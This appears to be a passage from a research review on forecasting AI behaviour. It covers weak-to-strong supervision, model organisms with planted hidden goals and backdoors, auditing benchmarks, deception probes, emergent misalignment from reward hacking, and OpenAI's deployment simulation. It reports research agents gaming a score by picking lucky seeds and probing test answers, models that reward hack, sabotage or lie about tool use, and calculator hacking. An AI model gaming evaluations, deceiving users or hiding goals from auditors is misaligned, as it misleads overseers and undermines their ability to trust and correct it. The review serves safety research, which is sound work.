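Wen, Ankner and colleagues provide some evidence from the other direction. Without using outside labels, their method searches for answers that the model finds mutually predictable and that don't contradict each other, then trains the model on them. They used it to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4 on production data that was not in its pretraining. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, although another AI model did the scoring.

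Memorised answers can't explain that result, but the model's training data surely included a lot about what makes a reply helpful. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model could not have learned about in training, the method did no better than chance. Knowledge that a model has but doesn't connect with the question might be just as hard to draw out.

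### Nine automated researchers

All these studies measure how well a method does on particular models and tasks. A forecast also requires evidence that a method which raises the PGR in one setting will help in another. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, comes closest to testing this.

The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The researchers then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models, share findings with the others and send its student's predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days,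 at a cost of about $18,000, and reached a best PGR of 0.97.

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they partly selected methods by their scores on the test questions. One tactic was to train the same model with many random seeds, keep the luckiest result and use it to train the next model. Agents also worked out some test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score, so the result needed checking on other data.

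On the other two tasks, the agents found ways to avoid the problem. In mathematics, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped solutions by which AI model had written them, because some models were right more often. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, so the usual check on unfamiliar data would not have revealed them.

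The researchers had therefore used only the chat task for the main search and kept mathematics and programming to test what it produced. They tried two of the agents' ideas on these tasks and could adjust the training settings but not the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where the best human-tuned method reached about half that. The second idea reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

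Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the second idea relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much less accurate for code. A developer could use this explanation to forecast where the idea will work by checking how accurate the model's answers are before training. But that check requires some known correct answers, and there are none for tasks that humans can't evaluate.

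### One attempt at production scale

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small Qwen models. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Compare its answers with the weak labels to estimate when the supervisor is reliable.
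3. Combine the two sources into corrected labels, relying more on the strong model where the supervisor seems unreliable.
4. Train the student on these labels, then use its answers to correct the labels again.

On Sonnet 4, the best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but its score of 0.78 is well below the record of 0.97. It may even be the method that failed on programming, since that one also relied on the untrained model's answers and neither account names the two ideas in the earlier test.

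Wen, Qiu and colleagues trace the problem to the first step, where Sonnet 4's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, because they only had it choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. The explanation is plausible, and they could test it by repeating the trial with better questions. If its preferences were then clear and the method still brought no gain, the explanation would be wrong.

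A single failure refutes the claim that a high PGR on small models guarantees a measurable gain on large ones, but it is very weak evidence about how often such methods carry over. Even if 95% of them did, about one trial in twenty would fail. The researchers also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so the result can't show which change mattered.

The trial may not have been a complete failure. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise, so it could reflect no effect or a small real one. The PGR also depends on how much training on true labels would have raised the score. A 0.5-point gain would be half the gap if true labels added 1 point, and a twentieth if they added 10.

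Sonnet 4 with known preference labels is also a stand-in, though a more realistic one than a small Qwen model. Because the researchers had labels to score the method against, they could see that it brought no clear gain. If they had been supervising a system on work nobody could evaluate, they might have made the same mistake in how they questioned the model and never noticed.

### Ten failures and larger models

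A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had more success in transferring methods to larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, developing training methods on a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

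Like PGR, the agents' score for each benchmark was the share of a gap that the method closed, in this case the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if performance on any one benchmark does not improve.

For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied one leading method for each behaviour to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement carried over. Most of the methods also did better in Petri, an audit in which another AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour.

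| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents tried to improve | PGR on one chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks for each behaviour |
| What they submitted | Predictions for the test questions | A trained model, without seeing the test questions |
| Defence against shortcuts | Researchers disqualified the cheating they found | An AI monitor approved the code before each run |
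| Larger model used | Claude Sonnet 4, in production training | Open models up to 4.7 times as large |

The number of benchmarks probably mattered, because when Chen and colleagues had agents improve performance on only one, the result did not generalise. This fits the April study, in which agents tended to exploit features specific to the data and models they had. The stricter rules also seem to have limited cheating. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score, and none of those attempts produced a method they reported. But they did not test each precaution separately, so it is unclear how much the hidden test questions or the monitor contributed to the transfer.

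The August methods also had an easier task, because they only had to improve on an untrained model and the larger models were fairly similar to the ones used in the search. More importantly, the benchmarks could score the behaviour directly, without a weak supervisor, whereas a weak-to-strong method has to identify which of its labels are wrong. The August results are therefore good evidence that some training methods also work on larger models, but only indirect evidence about supervision by people who make mistakes. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

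Some of the methods that produced gains may also have made the model worse at following precise instructions. All ten reported methods lowered its score on a test of this skill, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers accepted these methods because the drops were within the margin of error, but the test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. They had also used scores on the unseen benchmark to choose the methods for the larger models, so that benchmark was no longer a fully independent test at the larger size. The Petri audit was still independent because nobody had used it to choose these methods.

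Chen and colleagues also worked with a production model, but unlike in the April study, the agent searched on that model directly. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried to raise the model's score on a Petri audit, which is the same score the researchers report. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This shows that such a search can work at that scale, but it doesn't test whether a method found on small models would have carried over.

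### Non-experts in the middle

People can take the weak model's place if experts can check the results. Burns and colleagues mention this variant, called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. For example, people without medical training might supervise a model that answers medical questions, and doctors would then grade its answers. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts must not get help from the doctors during training, just as people supervising a more capable system would have no one to ask.

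Sandwiching replaces a weak model's mistakes with human ones, so it addresses the worry about imitation. It helps less with pretraining leakage, because the model has probably read what doctors have written. And a method that helps non-experts reach the level of doctors may not help doctors supervise a system that knows more than they do.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the answers came from records instead of experts. The task was to decide which of two blog posts had a male author. People got 60% of the test questions right, while a language model given true labels got about 80%. The model scored lower when given human labels as examples, but reached about 80% with the researchers' own method, which uses no outside labels. However, the five participants had labelled only 48 examples for the model and got 54% of them right, which is little better than chance.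 A larger set of more accurate human labels would be a fairer test of whether a model can learn from people and outdo them.

Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models, to check whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors. This would be a paired evaluation of the two kinds of supervisor, on questions that adults can answer.

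## Models trained to misbehave on purpose

Weak-to-strong experiments study ordinary models with unreliable supervisors, and none of those models hides a goal or deliberately lies to users. Researchers have few natural examples of models that do, so they train models, called model organisms, to have a known fault.

Biologists use "model organism" differently from AI researchers, to mean an ordinary animal they know very well, such as the laboratory mouse. *on model organisms 1*, a post by a member of Arcadia Impact's alignment team, instead compares AI models with planted behaviours to *disease models*, such as mice bred to develop tumours. Those mice typically get cancer while young and otherwise healthy, but many human patients are old and have weak immune systems, so a treatment that works in the mice may not work in people. Similarly, an AI model with a planted fault may show the same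 symptom as a real case but have little else in common with it.

### Three purposes

How closely a model organism must resemble a real misaligned model depends on what researchers want to learn from it. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* distinguishes three purposes.

| Type | Purpose | Example | What it must have in common with the real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | To test a safety method under hard conditions | A model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password | Very little, provided it is at least as hard to deal with |
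| Natural | To show that realistic training can cause a failure | A model that learns to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor | The way the failure arises |
| Constructed | To learn how a model with the trait behaves | A model trained on false documents so that it holds a chosen belief | The behaviour that follows from the trait |

Worst-case organisms depend on the bounding argument described earlier. A commenter on Ward's post objected that hoping the organism is harder than the real case is bad security practice. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the organism is harder.

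Researchers make a natural organism by changing something in a plausible training process and observing the result. They may make a constructed one by training directly for the trait, in a way no company would train a product. Ward therefore suggests building several constructed organisms by independent methods. If they all behave alike, the behaviour is more likely to come from the trait than from the training method.

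### What an organism can't rule out

Another commenter on the post observed that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but can't rule it out. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour, and found that the behaviour could persist through safety training. If safety training had removed it, they would have learned only that such training removes behaviour planted in that way. A fault that arose over months of ordinary training might be more deeply embedded.

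An auditing tool that finds every planted trait may still miss a natural one. Several studies since 2025 suggest that many planted traits are easier to find than natural ones.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually create organisms by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training on data concentrated on the intended trait. Szablewski and colleagues take the term from Cloud and Slocum. When every training example is about cakes, nothing in the training discourages the model from bringing up cakes when the subject is something else. Companies train their products on a much broader mixture of data.

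Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such effects inside 33 organisms. Some believed false facts, some gave dangerous advice, some were hiding a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, for each one. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and calculated

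trace at token j = average of (organism's activations − original model's activations)

for each of the first five tokens. They then translated this trace into words, or added it to the organism's activations while it was writing. With the trace added, the cat-loving model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about cat coffee.

An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the organism five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the trace identified it for 39%. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. An auditing tool that relies on such traces could therefore do very well on organisms but miss a fault that broad training caused in a product.

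Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If all the training documents share a subject, a model can predict them better by keeping that subject active all the time. To test this, they removed the part of the activations that lay along the trace. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

### The Model Organism Lottery

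Szablewski and colleagues studied how much an auditing tool's score depends on the way researchers made the organism. They chose three harmless quirks and planted each one in many different ways. The quirks were believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

The researchers trained two small base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters, with seven methods. Three methods used demonstrations of the quirk, documents that contained it, or pairs of replies in which the quirky one counted as better. Three more mixed the same kinds of data with an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh repeated a stage of the model's original training with quirky examples included in the data, which is closer to how a fault might arise at a company. This produced 42 organisms, or 61 counting repeats with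 reordered or newly generated data.

The most important control was to match how often the organisms showed the quirk. If a model made by one method mentioned submarines in 80% of military discussions and a model made by another did so in 10%, a tool would probably detect the first more easily. The comparison would then mostly measure the strength of the quirk rather than the effect of the training method. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of data and the size of the training steps until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On 435 test questions, nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the organism made by the seventh method. The rates were around 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines.

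Detection still varied widely between training methods. The researchers tested four tools, including an *activation oracle*, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave the oracle's answers to a second model, which had not been told the quirk, and had it try to name the quirk. Its average success rate on the trained organisms was 41.1%.

The researchers also made 96 *distilled* variants. For most of these, they had an organism write replies and then trained a clean model from the other family on those replies, so Gemma learned from OLMo and OLMo from Gemma. The variants showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did, but the oracle revealed it much less often.

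| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Repeating the original training stage with quirky examples | 10.8% |
| Learning from a trained organism, average | 16.3% |
| – teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| – teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| – teacher trained on pairs of replies | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that the original training data had an unnatural style, which left a trace in the model separate from the quirk. A distilled model learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary replies, so it may not pick up that style.

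The ranking of training methods rarely carried over from one quirk to another, or from OLMo to Gemma. The main regularity was that the seventh method usually produced some of the hardest organisms for the oracle. Reordering the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway. Generating new data for the submarine quirk changed the scores substantially, even though the new organisms mentioned submarines about as often.

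This is a serious problem for forecasting how well a tool will work on a real model. The trained and distilled organisms both stand in for a model with a natural quirk, but detection rates of 41% and 16% can't both be close to the rate for a real model, and the experiment doesn't show which is closer.

Models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a habit of mentioning submarines may leave different traces from a plan to deceive. Two models that mention submarines equally often may also behave differently, since one may mention them in passing while the other writes three paragraphs about them. The result is still enough to show that a tool's score on model organisms made in one way can't be assumed to hold for those made in another, whether or not small models resemble large ones.

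### Does diluting the data help?

Minder and colleagues had suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data as a simple remedy. They kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added web pages. Even 4,000 pages weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 pages, the agents' average grades for describing the training were no higher than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers recommended using as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended trait.

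Szablewski and colleagues did not find this pattern. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle substantially less successful in two cases and more successful in two, and had little effect in the other four.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Minder's team kept the number of false-fact documents fixed, and in one of their three models the belief in the false facts weakened along with the trace. Szablewski's team used other kinds of training data and a different main tool, and they adjusted the training to keep the quirk equally frequent, which may have restored some of the trace. Dilution seems to weaken one kind of trace in models trained on documents, but a tester can't assume that a diluted organism is a harder test.

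Wang and colleagues advise against mixing general chat data into an organism's training data unless there is another reason to. They trained organisms with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Adding chat data made the organisms' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. The organisms trained without it had almost no detectable trace to remove.

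### AuditBench and its rankings

Researchers also use model organisms to compare auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They instilled each behaviour using either demonstrations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

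An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many plain-text openings, which the target continued without the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the target's activations did less well overall, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

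The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers trained the targets. The text-completion tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, unsurprisingly, since those models had learned to continue such documents. They made up half the targets, so the tool must have averaged only about 31% on the other half. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and then received the stricter training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

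AuditBench can therefore support a claim such as "this tool helps this agent find behaviours planted with documents". It gives much less support to a general ranking of tools, because the averages depend on the share of document-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

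The ranking also depends on the agent. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had a simpler text-completion tool, which required it to write the openings itself, it never used the tool. In other cases a tool produced good evidence but the agent misread it. A more capable agent might get more out of the tools that did badly here.

### Damaged organisms

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that planting a trait often damages the rest of the model. The team tested model organisms from AuditBench and two other collections. Most did well on a standard test of knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably than the original models, and their preferences between outcomes were much less consistent.

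Some AuditBench models also repeated their training material without being asked. The training documents described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus. In a smaller set of AuditBench models trained on these documents, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. The team examined 300 of these and judged that 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. About half of the irrelevant ones also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

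An AuditBench author replied that the smaller models contributed little to the benchmark's main results, and that an unusual training format probably explained their broken reasoning. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. But the commenter agreed that planted traits are too conspicuous to be a good test of auditors.

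Another reply shows how a tool could exploit this. Independent researchers had an organism complete many short openings, then selected the completions to which the organism assigned much higher probability than a normal model did. These often contained leaked training text. The researchers report that an auditor with this tool succeeds on AuditBench 73% of the time, more than with any tool in the original comparison. They point out that a future deceptive model would not leak text this way, so the tool could rank first and still be useless on the models that matter.

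Damage can make a trait harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the Lottery organisms with a tool that translates activations into words. The tool revealed more about the quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among the team's own medical organisms, it revealed more about a racial bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in those that had kept more of their chat ability. Narrow training, by contrast, makes a trait easier to find. A tester who doesn't know which effect is larger can't use the organism as an upper or lower bound on how hard it would be to audit a healthy model with the same trait.

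The team also describes a cheap way to reduce the damage, which is to average the organism with the model it came from:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

One organism recommended aggressive treatment for young patients. When its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were averaged with the original model's, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as before averaging, and it fell below the required level only at q = 0.6 or less. Averaging also restored much of the lost medical accuracy. This makes an organism more like a normal model, but it doesn't show that a natural bias would look the same inside.

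### From bad code to cheating in training

*Emergent misalignment* is the best candidate for a model organism that anticipated a natural failure. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans, though the training data contained neither. The researchers had found that training a model on one narrow bad behavior can make it misbehave in other areas.

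Companies don't normally train models to write insecure code, but their training can reward bad habits by accident. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If the scoring program has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack on coding tasks from the company's real training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarizes that study as finding that the models became misaligned on every test, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

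The earlier model organism therefore predicted the right direction for a more realistic case. But that case was still partly artificial, because the researchers had described the cheats to the models in training documents or in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov mention reports that Claude rarely discovered the cheats without such descriptions.

Later attempts with other models gave weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. Most learned to cheat, but only some became more misaligned, and much of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague. One model failed that test 65% of the time, and a copy trained with a different random seed failed 39% of the time.

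Training on the documents about cheating may also have contributed to the misalignment. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after this training, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such rise. If the documents alone can raise misalignment, a study that uses them may overstate how much of it comes from the cheating itself.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, without the documents. They used a varied set of coding tasks with flawed scoring and let the models find the flaws themselves. Both learned to cheat, including on some tasks unlike those in training. But the training made essentially no difference to their results on Anthropic's tests of broader misalignment. Misalignment didn't appear even when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned system and then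 rewarded it for cheating anyway.

The same two models did become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them in the style of Betley's experiment. This is close to a paired evaluation, with narrow fine-tuning as the surrogate and reinforcement learning as a more realistic target. The surrogate correctly showed that these models could become broadly misaligned, but it incorrectly predicted what would happen when they learned to cheat.

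Yudelson and Ivanov don't conclude that such training is safe. Their tasks were less realistic than Anthropic's, Kimi was hard to train, and longer training might have given a different result. Roughly the same kind of cheating has now produced strong misalignment for one team, patchy misalignment for another and almost none for a third, but their experiments differed in too many ways to show why.

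Models may sometimes learn to misbehave by accident from very little bad data. *Countdown-Code* studies what happens when examples of cheating get into fine-tuning data taken from another model's output. When just 1% of the examples involved cheating, the new model learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. A company could plausibly miss that much, so this model organism is closer to ordinary training than one trained entirely on bad examples.

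### Trying the tools on lies nobody planted for research

Auditing tools can be tested more fairly on models that misbehave for reasons unrelated to the test. Models developed in China are convenient for this because they make false statements about some politically sensitive subjects, and testers can check the facts. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested methods for extracting hidden information on three families of models trained to keep secrets, and found that the methods helped. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested similar methods on the Chinese models. These included writing the start of the model's reply for it, fine-tuning it to be honest, and asking a model whether an answer was a lie.

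The Chinese models are not fully natural either. *on model organisms 1* points out that their developers deliberately censor them. But the developers do so for their own reasons, so a researcher's choice of training method does not shape the falsehoods. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses both kinds of test, with 90 politically sensitive questions for the Chinese models and eight model organisms made from a Qwen model. One organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. Running the same detectors on both tests can show whether those that do best on planted deception also do best on censorship.

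The detectors in that study are *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random deceptive reply as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on models instructed to lie scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. It also cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although that training was not designed to fool the probe. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest replies as more suspicious than deceptive ones.

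*The Truth Was Never Gone* found that a probe's success at detecting the truth when a model lies depended more on the examples used to train the probe than on whether the model lied on instruction or because training had rewarded it. An apparent difference between the two kinds of lying did not reappear in other model families. When a model answers honestly, its answer matches the truth, so a probe trained only on honest replies may learn to track the answer instead of the truth. Such probes scored near zero when the model lied. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive replies scored 1.0, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely every time.

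## Forecasting a release from replayed conversations

Model organisms help researchers study a fault they have chosen, but a company about to release an ordinary new model also needs to know how often that model will misbehave with real users. OpenAI forecasts these rates with a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations using the new model. Its June 2026 study is the fullest published case of a developer forecasting a language model's behaviour and then checking the forecasts against real use.

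### Procedure and data

Williams and colleagues cut off past conversations after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. They search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then finalise the instructions for the *graders*, language models that check whether a reply contains a given behaviour. The share of replies a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour, and the same graders score the new model's real conversations after release.

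Real people wrote every user message in the replay, so the method avoids the excessive politeness of simulated customers. But the real users can't react to the new model, so the replay stops after one reply. In early tests, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covers the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using the versions that reason in writing before they reply. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts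 apply only to part of the traffic.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind to the outcomes.

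### Which behaviours will become more common?

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across the three releases being forecast.

| Real change in the rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
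| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The result for large changes is impressive, though the hard prompts are a weak baseline. Someone who always predicted an increase would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content. None of the four models had failed any of the prompts in that category, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two.

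For these predictions, the researchers compared simulations of the new and old models. If the replay understates a behaviour equally for both, the predicted direction of change will still be right. The simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14 to 25 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 18 to 39.

Before release, a developer has only the forecast and the old model's real rate, so they don't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least that factor, and only five of the eight had the direction right. The other three predicted a fall, but the rates rose.

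### No better overall than last time's rates

Across all 20 behaviours and three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to get when rates vary widely, and the real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 alone is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. Their typical errors are also nearly the same, factors of about 1.7 and 1.8.

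The registered statistical test gave a similar result. It scores each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true, then averages the scores over the 20 behaviours. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation had no real advantage.

| Simulation compared with | Forecasts of 6 March | Forecasts of 20 April | After corrections |
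|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's rates | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Hard prompts | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, and both made its method look worse. It had miscalculated the hard-prompt estimates and entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Because the corrections came late, Williams and colleagues don't take the 0.047 as confirmation that the simulation beats the hard prompts. The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage in this test because they don't produce rates directly, so the team had to convert scores on them to rates with a line fitted to just three earlier models for each category.

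The individual forecasts varied greatly in quality. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
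| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. Its poor forecast for fabricated facts slightly outweighed that success in the overall score, because common behaviours affect that score most. Without calculator hacking, the simulation would have predicted almost as well as the old rates did.

The simulation beat the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. Looking only at the behaviours that changed more favours the simulation, because the old rates were bad forecasts for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a press report on the study, gives the success rates for direction, 92% and 54%, but omits the comparison with the old rates, so a reader could easily think the method forecasts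 rates much better than it does.

### Calculator hacking and the source of the errors

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. When they later replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search found it. A replay can therefore reveal a fault that is absent from the original conversations, though finding one common fault is little evidence of how many others the search would find.

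The study's worst error was its forecast of the same behaviour for GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, the number it collected for GPT-5.2, the forecast was based on three or four cases, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70.

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers waited for real conversations with GPT-5.4 and replayed those with GPT-5.4 as well, which gave them three comparisons.

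| Rates compared | What differs | Error measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, and its real replies | The replay and the real product | Environment |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and replaying its own | What users had written and the earlier replies | Traffic |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and its real replies | Both | Full forecast |

The first two errors multiply to give the third:

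forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ own-replay rate) × (own-replay rate ÷ real rate)

Suppose the forecast is 10 cases, GPT-5.4 produces 20 when replaying its own conversations, and the real number is 80. The change in traffic then accounts for a factor of 2 and the replay environment for a factor of 4, which together make the forecast 8 times too low. If the real number had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have been exactly right despite both.

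The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since removed this difference.

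This is good news for the method because engineers can repair a replay system but can't stop users from changing their habits. A team can also check for environment errors before a release by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the results with its real replies. The next model may use its tools differently, so passing this check doesn't guarantee that its replay will be accurate.

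The small traffic error may not carry over to other releases. The releases studied were a few months apart and belonged to one family of chatbots, so people probably used them in much the same way. A model with a major new ability would attract requests that hardly appear in the old conversations. Traffic also changes without a new model. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases, although OpenAI's adjustments to its models after launch may explain part of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think using only the latest ones might have worked better.

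### Replaying work that depends on tools

Coding agents' sessions are harder to replay, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other computers. Restoring all of these to their earlier state is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage the test is supposed to forecast.

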